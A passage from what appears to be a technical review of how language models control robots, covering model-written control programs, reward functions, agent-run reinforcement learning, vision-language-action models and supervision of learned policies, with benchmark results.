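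In simulated tests with blocks and bowls, where both the instructions and the objects were new, the programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks and 62% of those that required spatial reasoning. CLIPort, a learned policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed almost none of them. On familiar spatial tasks, CLIPort did better, completing 97% compared with the programs' 89%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such programs can do only what the available control functions support.

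### A robot dog and a drone

Anthropic tested a similar arrangement on a four-legged robot. In August 2025, eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and spent a day programming robots to fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, which could not do the tasks on its own. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher only connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

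Both human teams had completed four of these tasks: connecting to the robot's camera, connecting to its laser scanner, writing a program to steer the robot, and tracking its position. The fifth was to detect the ball. Opus 4.7 completed all five in each of three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
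| Time for all five tasks | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Each condition had only one team of four people, so the human times are only a rough basis for comparison, and the team without Claude needed a hint to connect to its robot at all. But the difference is too large for chance to explain. The teams spent much of their time finding out which of several ways of connecting to the robot worked, partly because some of the advice online was wrong. Opus 4.7 quickly found the best one.

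The model did not have to control the robot's legs directly in any of these tasks. During the first phase, a team told its robot to walk forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The command specified a speed and a duration but no joint angles. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved developing a policy for the motors, so the manufacturer's controller must have handled walking and balance.

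Opus 4.7 failed at the part of the task that depended most on movement. Its program walked the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. People steering the robot by hand succeeded with gentle nudges because they could see the ball drift off course and adjust the next push. The human team that got as far as programming an autonomous fetch also failed. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, which shows that the robot and its walking controller were good enough. Ilie and colleagues think current models would very likely succeed with more time and better supporting software.

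In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models wrote software for a four-rotor drone that had to find a person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, divided the job into five tasks: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and following them. It compared the software from 15 models with software its own staff had developed with the help of coding agents.

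In its best runs, Claude Fable 5, the strongest model, matched or beat the reference software on every task except building the map. Its average result did so on only three of the five tasks. On the real drone, its program followed a person more closely than the reference software did. But errors in the map carried over into navigation, and the drone flew into a wall where the program's map showed a doorway.

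Anthropic and Andon Labs don't specify what kept the drone level, but stabilisation is not among the five tasks. On ordinary drones, firmware called a flight controller keeps the aircraft level without pilot input. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), which describes an AI-written control station for drones, excluded this firmware as too large a project. ArduPilot, one such flight controller, has about a million lines of code. Similar firmware almost certainly stabilised the drone in Project Pilot too, while the model's program determined where it flew.

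### Taking the ready-made functions away

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these programs depend on functions that people have designed. It tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, and ran each task 100 times at each level of help. At the easiest level, a program could ask for the exact position of an object by name and send the gripper there. At the hardest, the model had no examples of how to use the functions, and its program had to find the object's outline in the image, convert pixels and depth readings into positions in the room, choose a grasp, calculate the joint angles and send them to the arm.

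Success fell steadily as the models received less help, and programs that no longer ran explain only part of the decline. At the hardest level, no model matched the programs that seven of the researchers had written with the same functions. Those programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. The comparison was demanding because the researchers could test and correct their programs for as long as they liked, while the models had one attempt. The researchers took less than a day on cube tasks, but two to three weeks each on inserting a peg and handing over an object. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so newer models might do better.

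Even at the hardest level, other software did a lot of the motor work. One function available at that level solves the inverse kinematics, and another proposes grasps using Contact-GraspNet, a neural network trained for that purpose. Most of what Fu and colleagues removed was the geometry and bookkeeping that connect these components. The decline in success therefore shows how well the models handle that connecting work, but gives little evidence about whether they could replace the components.

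They then built CaP-Agent0, which uses the low-level functions but can check the result and write more code during a trial. It has three additions:

- **A description of changes:** a separate vision-language model describes in words how the scene has changed. In the earlier tests, adding camera images directly had lowered success, while such descriptions raised it.
- **A library:** nine general-purpose functions, which a model selected from programs that had worked.
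- **Several drafts:** at each turn, the system requests nine candidate programs and has a model combine them into one.

CaP-Agent0 matched or outperformed the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, but it could look again and retry, whereas the human-written programs ran only once. This helped when a wheeled robot had to find a radio and pick it up. CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 56% of trials and the human-written program in 36%, mainly because the agent moved the robot to get a better view when the robot was too close to see the radio.

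The models also contributed some useful knowledge about grasping. In one case, the grasp network rated several sideways grasps highly, and the agent wrote a filter that accepted only grasps from above, which are more reliable on a table. If there were none, the program used the network's highest-rated grasp. The rule is sensible, but a person could state it in a sentence, and it doesn't require controlling a finger.

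CaP-Agent0 succeeded in only 12 to 26% of trials on altered versions of the LIBERO household tasks. It did better than the learned policy π0.5 when the instruction named a different object, but worse on two of the three groups of tasks when the objects had swapped places. The image software confused a can of alphabet soup with one of tomato sauce, and the arm knocked things over because the system didn't plan around obstacles. *MobiAgent* (2026) compares its own system with *CaP-X* on a mobile robot and finds that *CaP-X* reaches the object reliably but often fails to grasp it. Fu and colleagues call programs of this kind brittle for insertion and pouring, which need continuous feedback during contact.

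A smaller experiment separates errors in the program from errors in the movement. When asked to put a red cube on a green one, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a program that opened the gripper at the green cube without ever picking up the red one. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its programs completed the task in simulation. On a real arm, its programs stacked the cubes in 19 of 25 trials, up from 3 before training, compared with 21 for a human-written program. The arm, the grasp network and the motion software stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from calling them in a better order and with better numbers.

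Speed is less of a problem when a language model writes the robot's program than when it controls the robot directly. With one attempt per trial, Gemini 3 Pro took 7 to 24 seconds to write a program for stacking cubes, and the program covered the entire movement. With retries and descriptions of the scene, a trial took just under two minutes. *ASPIRE* (2026) saves further effort by keeping successful repairs for later tasks. After one robot located a radio but failed to approach it, the agent saved its correction as a reusable routine for trying several angles.

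### Writing the controller itself

Writing robot software is harder for a language model when it has no ready-made functions for walking or grasping. Berman and colleagues had models write Python controllers that turned a robot's measurements directly into motor commands. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote controllers that kept the simulated Go2 quadruped balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the models managed under direct control, when they commanded the motors step by step. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers of similar quality but were far worse at direct control.

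Some models can evidently write down a rule for balancing that they can't carry out themselves. A likely reason is that a program repeats the same arithmetic exactly every cycle, whereas a language model has to work out each command anew. Controllers for standing robots are also common in published code, so a model may know the standard solution even if it can't predict how a particular robot will tip. The models' failure with the humanoid fits this explanation, because its many joints leave much less room for error.

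### Writing a reward instead of a movement

A language model can also specify only what counts as a good movement and leave an optimiser to find one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview, describes how Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Yu and colleagues, did this. The language model set the parameters of a reward, and a model-based controller searched for the actions that maximised it while the robot moved. The user saw the result at once and could ask for changes.

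SayTap, which Google researchers also presented in 2023, had a language model specify when each foot of a quadruped should touch the ground. The model wrote a row of ones and zeros for each foot, with one meaning contact and zero meaning the foot is in the air. For a trot, diagonally opposite feet have the same row. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then moved the joints to produce that pattern and kept the robot upright, so the language model only needed knowledge of gaits.

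Eureka combined language models with full reinforcement learning. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as code, and a simulator trained a separate policy with each of them. The model then received statistics on every term of the reward and wrote an improved set. The cylinder that GPT-6 Astra could not keep turning with its simulated fingers shows what this involves. A simple reward for turning it at 1 radian per second could be

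r = exp(−(ω − 1)² / 0.25) − 20·d

where ω is the cylinder's speed of rotation and d its distance in metres from where it should stay in the hand. Dropping the cylinder ends the attempt.

The formula has a flaw, because it can score clumsy turning below not moving at all. A hand that grips the cylinder without turning it earns 0.02 per step. A policy early in training that turns it at half the required speed earns 0.37 for the rotation but loses 0.40 if the cylinder drifts by 2 cm, for a total of −0.03. Training may therefore settle on a firm grip, and the statistics would then show a drift penalty near zero and almost no reward for rotation. If the language model reduces the drift penalty's factor from 20 to 5, the same clumsy turning earns 0.27, so the reward favours turning over gripping.

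Over millions of simulated steps, the policy learns which finger to lift and when another has to take the weight, neither of which this formula specifies. Whoever writes the reward has to know which quantities matter and roughly how large they are, and training can reveal mistakes even about these. A model that can't turn the cylinder itself could therefore still write a reward for turning it.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka wrote rewards at the level of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, including one where a hand spins a pen. Part of this success comes from generating many candidates and keeping the best. Each candidate requires a full training run, so the method takes a lot of compute, as the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, the model instead revises its controller code after each attempt, which takes less compute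 but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

A reward that works well in simulation may still be useless on a robot. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a policy trained with one of Eureka's rewards didn't move a real Go1 quadruped forward. A successor, DrEureka, adds a safety instruction to the prompt for the reward, and the resulting policy walked at 1.21 m/s. When the model also set how widely to vary the simulated physics, the best policy reached 1.83 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for a human-designed version. So the model contributed a judgement of what could go wrong on a real robot and which conditions might vary.

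### Agents that run the training

In 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude could not yet train a controller for a quadruped fully autonomously. By March 2026, Claude was doing most of that work in a project that Khandelwal and Gupta describe in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026). The robot, a simulated quadruped with 12 joints, had to follow speed commands over rough ground. People chose the general direction, while Claude edited the code, started more than 70 training runs on four graphics processors, stopped the bad runs and decided what to try next.

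Much of this was ordinary engineering. The simulator kept freezing, and Claude tested several explanations before tracing the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs and switching to smoother ground. In publicly available code, it also found four reward terms that the project lacked, including one for moving diagonal legs together and one for keeping the two sides of the body symmetrical. Claude reduced its first penalties because they were so severe that the robot collapsed immediately.

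In the best run, the robot stayed upright for the full time in 97% of attempts, with an average speed error of 0.26 m/s, and repeated runs confirmed the result. The reward rose from about 7 to 116 by the eighth of 14 rounds, but the two numbers aren't comparable because Claude had changed the scoring rule. The terrain had also become easier, and nobody tested the policy on a physical robot. Claude contributed by diagnosing failed experiments and adapting known solutions, which is also much of what human engineers do in this field.

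Berman and colleagues gave models less time and fewer resources. On simple control problems, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller in Python. One exception was the two-flipper ball game, where GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. Besides the four-hour limit, the models had, by default, at most 32 simulated copies of each legged robot, whereas Rudin and colleagues used 4,096. The models' failure to train a humanoid to stand up therefore doesn't show that an agent with normal equipment would fail.

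*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) moved the whole process onto real robot arms. People first helped the agents build software that checks whether each attempt succeeded and then resets the scene. To detect an inserted pin, for example, an agent combined the pin's alignment in the camera image, the height of the gripper and the estimated force. The agents then worked without human help. They read research papers, changed the training code, ran it on the robots and studied the recordings. They could train a neural network, write a program by hand, or combine the two.

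The resulting policies succeeded in up to 99% of trials on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, with eight retries allowed per trial. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded in fewer than half of them would reach 99%, so the figure doesn't show that the policies are precise on the first attempt. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure because a working robot also needs to be able to recover from a miss. Using eight robots instead of one cut the training time for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, but the agents used disproportionately more tokens.

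Tasks involving contact were still harder on a real robot than in simulation. All three agents, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, wrote programs that pushed a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed on the real table, where friction varied between trials.

The newer GPT-6 Astra had failed to insert a plug when it controlled a real robot directly. The plugs and pins were different, and Astra had only a few tries, so the two results don't fairly compare the models, but they do show how much the method matters. An agent that trains a policy doesn't need to work out in advance how hard to press or which way the pin will slip, as long as it can detect when the pin is in and the robot can keep trying.

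## Language models combined with learned motor policies

If a suitable motor policy already exists, engineers can use a language model to set its goals or correct its proposed movements, rather than have the model write or train a new policy. They can also use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs the movements itself. Some robots combine both approaches, with a general language model supervising a VLA and a whole-body controller keeping the robot upright. Experiments must be specially designed to measure how much each component contributes to such a robot's success.

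### How a vision-language model becomes a VLA

The usual training data are demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (Minelli, Langella and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a Unitree Go2 quadruped with an arm on its back. The operator moved a second arm, which the robot's arm copied, and used handheld controllers to make the robot walk and tilt. Five times a second, the software recorded the camera images and a command of 11 numbers: three for the walking speed and turning rate, one for the tilt of the body, six for the arm's joint angles and one for the gripper. Each recording also came with an instruction in words.

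The team then fine-tuned MolmoAct2, a VLA already trained on data from other robots, to predict the operator's commands from the images, the robot's state and the instruction. A learned walking policy carries out the walking and tilting commands, so the VLA does not control the leg joints directly.

Language models output tokens, so the earliest VLAs turned movements into tokens too. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, divided the range of each number in a command into 256 intervals and used one token for each interval, so the model could produce a movement the same way it produces a sentence. If a hand can move up to 10 cm in either direction per command, one interval is about 0.8 mm, which is fine enough for most tasks. This method is slow because the model generates one token at a time. A movement of 50 commands for two arms, with seven numbers per arm, would take 700 tokens.

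Many newer VLAs therefore have a separate action network that outputs a whole sequence of commands, called a chunk, as continuous numbers. Engineers often train this network by flow matching. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QuadArm-VLA*, used it to adapt π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, to another Go2 with an arm. During training, software mixes the demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

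X = τ·ε + (1 − τ)·A

Apart from one addition described below, the network v learns to minimise

E[ ‖v(X, τ, o, ℓ) − (ε − A)‖² ]

where o is what the robot observes and ℓ the instruction. The difference ε − A is the direction from the demonstrated movement towards the noise. To produce a new movement, the software starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Suppose that the right value for one number is 4 and the random start is −2. The difference is −6, so ten steps of one tenth each add 0.6 at a time and arrive at 4.

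Flow matching also handles situations with more than one good action. If half the demonstrators pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the bottle. With flow matching, different random starting points can lead the hand to one side or the other.

Engineers have to choose how many seconds of movement each chunk should cover. Minelli and colleagues first used one second, but the robot moved jerkily because each new plan replaced the old one before the motion had settled. With three seconds, the robot carried out commands that no longer matched what its cameras showed. Two seconds was a workable compromise. The team also had to switch off the model's ability to reason about depth because it made the model too slow for a walking robot.

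Gaps between chunks are dangerous for a robot on legs. Xu and colleagues therefore added a training step in which the network receives the first few actions of a chunk as already fixed and learns to continue from them. The robot can then execute one chunk while the network computes the next. Without this step, average progress fell from 90% to 33% on fetching a bottle and putting it in a basket, and from 78% to zero on a drawer task.

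Google DeepMind's VLAs now also control more of a robot's body. In July, Parada (2026) announced whole-body control "from feet to fingertips" in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The current version followed in November, and in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. Google also offers a separate model for reasoning about robot tasks. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) recommend it for understanding video, orchestrating tools and coordinating several robots.

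### What pretraining contributes

The main argument for starting with a vision-language model is that its knowledge of words and images should carry over to new tasks. Testing this requires training similar networks with and without the earlier training on text. Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots*, but for a planner that directs motor policies rather than a vision-language-action model (VLA). Their Go2 quadruped must cross a room where boxes may block its way. The planner receives the instruction and the positions of everything as text, then chooses a skill (walking or pushing), an object and a target position.

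They trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion weights, on about 8,000 synthetic examples. For comparison, they trained a network of the same type from scratch, and another they had designed for this task and its structured data. The last two rows of the table concern a sequence that was not in the training examples, in which the robot has to push one box aside, walk to a second box and push it to the goal.

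| Test | Pretrained language model | Same type of network, from scratch | Purpose-built network, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task: clear the way, then walk to the goal | 109 of 120 | 63 of 120 | 101 of 120 |
| New task: skills in the right order | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| New task: whole plan works | 12 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Pretraining made a large difference to the networks that worked with text. The purpose-built network put the steps in the right order without pretraining, but it sent the robot to the wrong places, so none of its plans worked. This is surprising because people usually expect language training to help with the order of the steps, not with geometry. Jetti and colleagues point out that the networks also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining.

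Learning new movements seems to depend heavily on earlier robot data. Xu and colleagues' robot learned to pick up and carry an object with 200 demonstrations, but it made no progress on pushing a box with 100 and needed 400 to reach 90%. They suspect that π0.5's earlier training included many examples of picking and placing but few of pushing. When they first trained π0.5 on two other tasks with the same robot, 100 demonstrations of box-pushing were enough for 65% progress. Neither of those tasks involved pushing a box, so the model apparently benefited from training on the same robot.

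Minelli and colleagues also found that training data limited their robot more than the network did. Increasing the number of grasping demonstrations from 131 to 233, with more varied starting positions, reduced the error in the predicted hand position from 69 to 48 mm. Most of the improvement came at the start of the task, when the robot positions its body so that the arm can reach the cube. Adjusting more of the network's weights made no difference. The team measured these errors by comparing predictions with recordings. They have demonstrated the task on the real robot but have not yet measured a success rate.

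### Motor data from human video and simulation

Some researchers take movement data from videos of people because collecting it by remotely controlling a robot is slow. Software has to estimate the person's pose in every frame, convert it to the robot's proportions and work out where the objects are.

Xu and colleagues explain that humanoid systems rely on recorded human movement both to train the whole-body controller and to provide the format for the VLA's commands. A quadruped with an arm on its back has no human counterpart to imitate, so the team trained a controller by reinforcement learning to coordinate the arm and body, and used that controller's simulated movements in place of human recordings.

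*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, from the Galbot team, tests the video approach. Astra combined existing programs into a pipeline that turns first-person videos into a simulated scene and a motion for a humanoid. The motion specifies how the pelvis, wrists and ankles move and how the hands close. In one of three cases, the simulated robot opened a bin with its pedal, dropped an apple inside and let the lid close. In the other two, it lost the apple while lifting it. In another recording, the reconstruction placed a bottle a few centimetres from its true position, and this error alone made the grasp fail. A video can therefore supply the order and rough shape of a movement, but the grasp needs more precise information. The *ToolDex* experiments also suggest this, since replaying human hand movements mostly failed.

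In *RoMA*, Hu, Diao and colleagues (November 2026) had GPT-6 Astra write 5,000 simulated environments instead of using recordings of people or real robots. Each environment had a robot arm, some objects, an instruction and a program that tested whether the task was complete. The test had to reject the starting state, accept the solved state and reject any near misses that Astra had constructed, such as swapping only one of two objects. Astra revised about a fifth of the environments after checks like these exposed a fault.

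Astra then attempted the tasks itself, using only the images and numbers that a robot would have. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model with 27 billion weights, on 6,835 of the successful attempts. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with the completion test as the reward. The resulting model, RoMA-27B, writes short commands, such as moving the fingertips a given number of centimetres, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. It has no separate action network. It locates objects by the same line-of-sight geometry that Astra used for the tube.

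Training in more environments raised the success rate on LIBERO-Pro, a set of altered household tasks in a different simulator, from 11% with 100 environments to 56% with 5,000. The original Qwen model reached only 3%. Most of the improvement came from imitating Astra's solutions, since reinforcement learning raised the final figure only from 53% to 56%. PEAR-27B, which had been trained on LIBERO tasks, scored higher, at 66%. However, RoMA-27B led on RoboLab's 120 tasks with 39.3%, compared with 28.0% for π0.5 and 36.8% for the best policy trained on real robot recordings.

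RoMA-27B also succeeded in 23 of 30 trials on a real arm, although its training included no real camera images of this robot. The successes included two of three attempts to lower a roll of tape over an upright can with only millimetres of clearance. Its scores on tests of mathematics and image understanding stayed close to those of the original model, so learning to move an arm did not noticeably damage its other abilities.

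The original Qwen model could already point to objects in images and do the arithmetic, yet it almost always failed. Its knowledge from text and images was not enough, and it needed thousands of examples of applying that knowledge to an arm. Those examples came from Astra, a far more capable model, so the experiment doesn't show that a 27-billion-weight model could have discovered the skill on its own. RoMA-27B takes an average of 4.75 seconds per reply, which is fast enough only if nothing moves by itself. For moving targets or controlled forces, Hu and colleagues suggest adding a small, fast controller beneath it.

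### Slow models above fast policies

Jetti and colleagues' quadruped shows how a slow model can work with a fast policy. Its layers run at very different rates:

| Layer | What it does | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Chooses the skill, the object and the target position | About 1 Hz |
| Learned policy | Outputs target angles for the 12 leg joints | 50 Hz |
| Joint controllers | Calculate the torques | 200 Hz |

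The policy issues about 50 commands in the time the language model takes to produce one answer. The software calls the language model only when a skill has finished, so the model acts less than once per second. While the robot is pushing a box, for example, only the policy responds to what happens.

This arrangement removes the time limit that made direct control of balance impossible, but the language model has to choose goals that the policy can reach. In 45 trials on the real robot, the robot completed the task only 34 times, although the language model put the skills in the right order 44 times. Some of the target positions the model chose left the path blocked. Others left the box on the robot's right, because the model had no information that the pushing policy had learned to push mainly with the left side of the body. In two further failures, the pushing policy drove the robot out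 of the room.

Prompting a larger model instead of training a small one made the planner slower but no better. In simulation, GPT-5.5 solved 94 of the 120 familiar tasks and took about seven seconds per action, compared with half a second for the trained model. It did better on the new sequence when its prompt described and demonstrated that sequence, succeeding 22 times out of 30, but it succeeded only twice without that help.

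Delay still matters whenever the language model has to react. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, a simulated robot 25 cm tall takes an average of 2.6 seconds to respond to a spoken command, while its walking policy computes an output in 0.2 milliseconds. A larger robot walking at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.3 m in 2.6 seconds, so a spoken order to stop might come too late.

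### GPT-6 Astra as a supervisor

Astra can also supervise a policy much more closely than this. In the Galbot team's tests on RoboDojo, π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps for both arms, and Astra either accepts up to 15 of them or substitutes a correction of up to five steps. This combination succeeded in 24 of 50 trials on ten tasks, while Astra alone succeeded in 13 trials from the same starting positions. The robot followed π0.5 in 85.6% of the steps and Astra's corrections in the rest.

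Astra combined with the learned policy π0.5 did much better than Astra alone at tasks that require coordinated movement. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100, the combination scored 100 for folding clothes and 64 for building a tower, while Astra alone scored 40 and 12. Astra did better without π0.5 when the difficulty was choosing the right objects. For sorting objects by type, it scored 100 alone and 71 with π0.5.

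The share of steps doesn't measure how much each model contributed to success, because one correction at the right moment can decide a trial. The published success rates of π0.5 on these tasks average 16%. If π0.5 and Astra never succeeded in the same situation, choosing the better of the two every time would give a success rate of about 42%. The combination's 48% is slightly higher, so it may have completed some trials that neither would have completed alone, but 50 trials are too few to establish this.

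A policy helps only if its movements suit the task. π0.5 had task-specific training for RoboDojo but not for RoboLab, where Astra succeeded in 46 of 50 trials with π0.5 and 49 without it.

The same pattern appeared on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for an arm on a wheeled base. The Galbot team ran 75 trials with each arrangement, all from the same starting states:

| Type of task | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
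|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions from π0.5's training | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Longer tasks from its training | 3 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Longer tasks that were new to it | 1 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

On the new tasks, Astra seems to have done worse with the π0.5 policy than without it, although a difference of five trials could be chance. Alone, π0.5 completed about half the familiar single actions but almost none of the new combinations, so whatever it had kept from its language training helped little with them. It also set up a mug at a coffee machine in three of five trials, while Astra failed every attempt at this task, with and without the policy. Astra could evidently interfere with a policy that was doing well.

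How often Astra intervenes also affects the result. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) compares several forms of supervision on RoboDojo. In one, Astra names subgoals and π0.5 carries them out without further checks. In the others, Astra can accept, change or reject each proposed hand movement before the robot executes it.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens (millions) |
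|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra names subgoals for π0.5 | 5.8% | 0.39 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.56 |
| Astra reviews every proposed action | 23.6% | 7.66 |
| Astra reviews four actions at a time | 25.8% | 2.80 |

Subgoals used few tokens but did not raise the success rate. A better instruction can't help a policy that largely ignores instructions, as many policies did in *ManipScope*. Reviewing every action raised the success rate but used three times as many tokens as Astra did alone. Reviewing four actions at a time worked at least as well and used only 9% more tokens than Astra alone, so most of the extra checking was unnecessary. The highest success rate in these tests, 54.2%, also required demonstrations and used 19.3 million tokens.

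Earlier language models were often worse than no supervisor. In July, Berman and colleagues paired several models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). On the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, which MolmoAct does well, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often replaced proposals that would have worked. On three new tasks, which MolmoAct never completed alone, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a substantial share of trials. Older Claude models followed the VLA about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Supervision therefore helps mainly when the policy is weak and the supervisor can recognise its mistakes.

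### Humanoids with ready-made balance

Astra could not compose a walk for the G1 humanoid, but it did far better when it only had to specify where the robot should go. The Galbot team tested this on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks such as walking, crawling, pushing a box and opening a door. Astra chose walking speeds and turning rates, or positions for the pelvis and wrists, and pretrained whole-body controllers turned these into movement 50 times a second.

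Astra scored higher than all three published reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks. The comparison is uneven because these methods had to learn everything from the reward, including how to stay upright, and because Astra received written guidance and exact information about the scene. Even so, Astra's average score reached the benchmark's success threshold on only six tasks. It failed to open the door far enough to walk through. It also failed at the stairs, where the robot fell in one run and retreated in the other.

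On SIMPLE, another simulated benchmark, Astra directed a G1 through six tasks that involved picking up, carrying and handing over objects, and succeeded in 50 of 60 trials. Astra revised its own written instructions after each trial, while the whole-body controller stayed the same. Astra succeeded in 80% of trials of handing a carton from one hand to the other, but the benchmark doesn't require the carton to stay secure after the first hand lets go. The team repeated this task in three scenes where Astra had succeeded, adding a check that the hold was secure, and Astra passed in two.

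Many of the handover failures occurred because moving the receiving hand made the controller adjust the robot's posture, which shifted the hand holding the carton. A controller that keeps the robot upright can therefore disturb a grasp that Astra has just secured.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports two short tests on a real G1. In one, Astra commanded the arm joints and opened or closed the hands to pick up an object from a table and drop it elsewhere. It succeeded in two of three trials. In the other, Astra sent speed commands to the manufacturer's walking controller, and the robot turned, approached its target and stopped in all three trials. Astra reasons much more slowly than the robot moves, so these tests show that it can supervise a humanoid slowly, but not that it could respond if somebody bumped into the robot.

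### Navigation with ready-made steps

Navigation requires even less of the motor layer. In the Galbot team's navigation tests, Astra received one camera image at a time and chose between moving forward, turning and stopping. The simulator carried out the movements as steps of 25 cm or turns of 30 degrees, with no legs to keep balanced.

In two sets of 50 trials, Astra followed written directions through a building. In two other sets, it had to find a type of object without directions. The path-weighted score weights each success by how close the route was to the shortest possible one. The team also ran LightNav-0, a learned navigation policy, on the same trials.

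| Task and data set | Astra, success | Astra, path-weighted score | LightNav-0, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow directions (RxR) | 92% | 77% | 72% |
| Follow directions (R2R) | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Find an object (HM3D) | 82% | 44% | 66% |
| Find an object (MP3D) | 56% | 22% | 20% |

Astra also had a higher success rate than the other four navigation policies on every set for which the team had results. However, LightNav-0 had to use a camera setting other than its published one, which may have lowered its scores. Astra's searches for objects were inefficient. The HM3D figures imply that its successful routes were typically almost twice as long as necessary, while those in RxR were about 20% longer than necessary.

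The same model reached the goal in 46 of 50 RxR trials, but in none of its five attempts when it had to compose a humanoid's steps. Navigation can still be difficult for language models when something else does the walking. Astra succeeded in only nine of 23 navigation and search trials with a real wheeled robot, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*.

The older models that Berman and colleagues tested had similar trouble on a real Go2 with a pretrained walking policy. None could steer it through one lap of an office corridor using its camera. They missed openings, or reported having turned a corner that the robot had not yet reached. In one run, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards the target table's reflection in a glass door, and the researchers had to stop the robot. In simulation, giving the models the robot's heading in degrees helped every configuration.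 A depth map made little difference.

### Changing one layer at a time

These success rates measure whole systems, so they don't show how much skill the language model has. Researchers can find out by replacing one layer and keeping the rest the same. Xu and colleagues did this on the drawer task with their real quadruped. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two ways of commanding the body. With hand targets, one learned controller moved the arm and legs together. With joint targets, the VLA specified the arm's joint angles and the tilt of the body, and a separate learned policy moved the legs.

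| VLA | Progress with hand targets | Progress with joint targets |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 40% | 78% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0% | 62% |

The rows show the effect of the controller and its commands, and the columns show the effect of the VLA. The joint targets added 38 percentage points for π0.5 and 62 for GR00T. They also reduced the gap between the two VLAs from 40 points to 16, so the measured difference between models depends on the control layer beneath them. Hand targets had worked well for the human operators who recorded the demonstrations because people notice and correct small errors, which a VLA does not do in the middle of a chunk of actions.

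Xu and colleagues trained three versions of the lower layer, a separate leg policy, and testing these alone would have been misleading. In simulation, all three brought the hand to within 3.1 to 3.3 cm of its target on average. On the real robot, with the same vision-language-action (VLA) recipe, only one worked well, and another shook so badly that the robot made no progress on any of the five tasks.

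On HumanoidBench's walking task, the Galbot team also ran the whole-body controller with a simple script in place of Astra. The script averaged 706 points with one stepping rhythm and 747 with a faster one, both above the success threshold of 700. Astra averaged 849, but since the script also passed, success at this task is little evidence of what Astra can do. The maze is better evidence because the robot has to slow down and turn at the right places, although Astra received the maze's layout in advance.

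The obstacle course described earlier isolated Astra's contribution to walking better than the trials on the real G1, because only the planner differed between Astra's attempts and PASSAGE's successful run. The real G1 walked up to its target in all three trials, but there was no such comparison, and a short script might have done as well.

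## What robots do outside the laboratory

A warehouse robot must repeat its job thousands of times, whereas most of the experiments described so far ended after a few dozen attempts. Some companies have published figures from robots in commercial use, mostly about their own products. In these reports, the robots that learned their movements run VLAs or other trained policies. None of the deployments appears to use a general language model to control a robot directly.

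### Where the humanoids went

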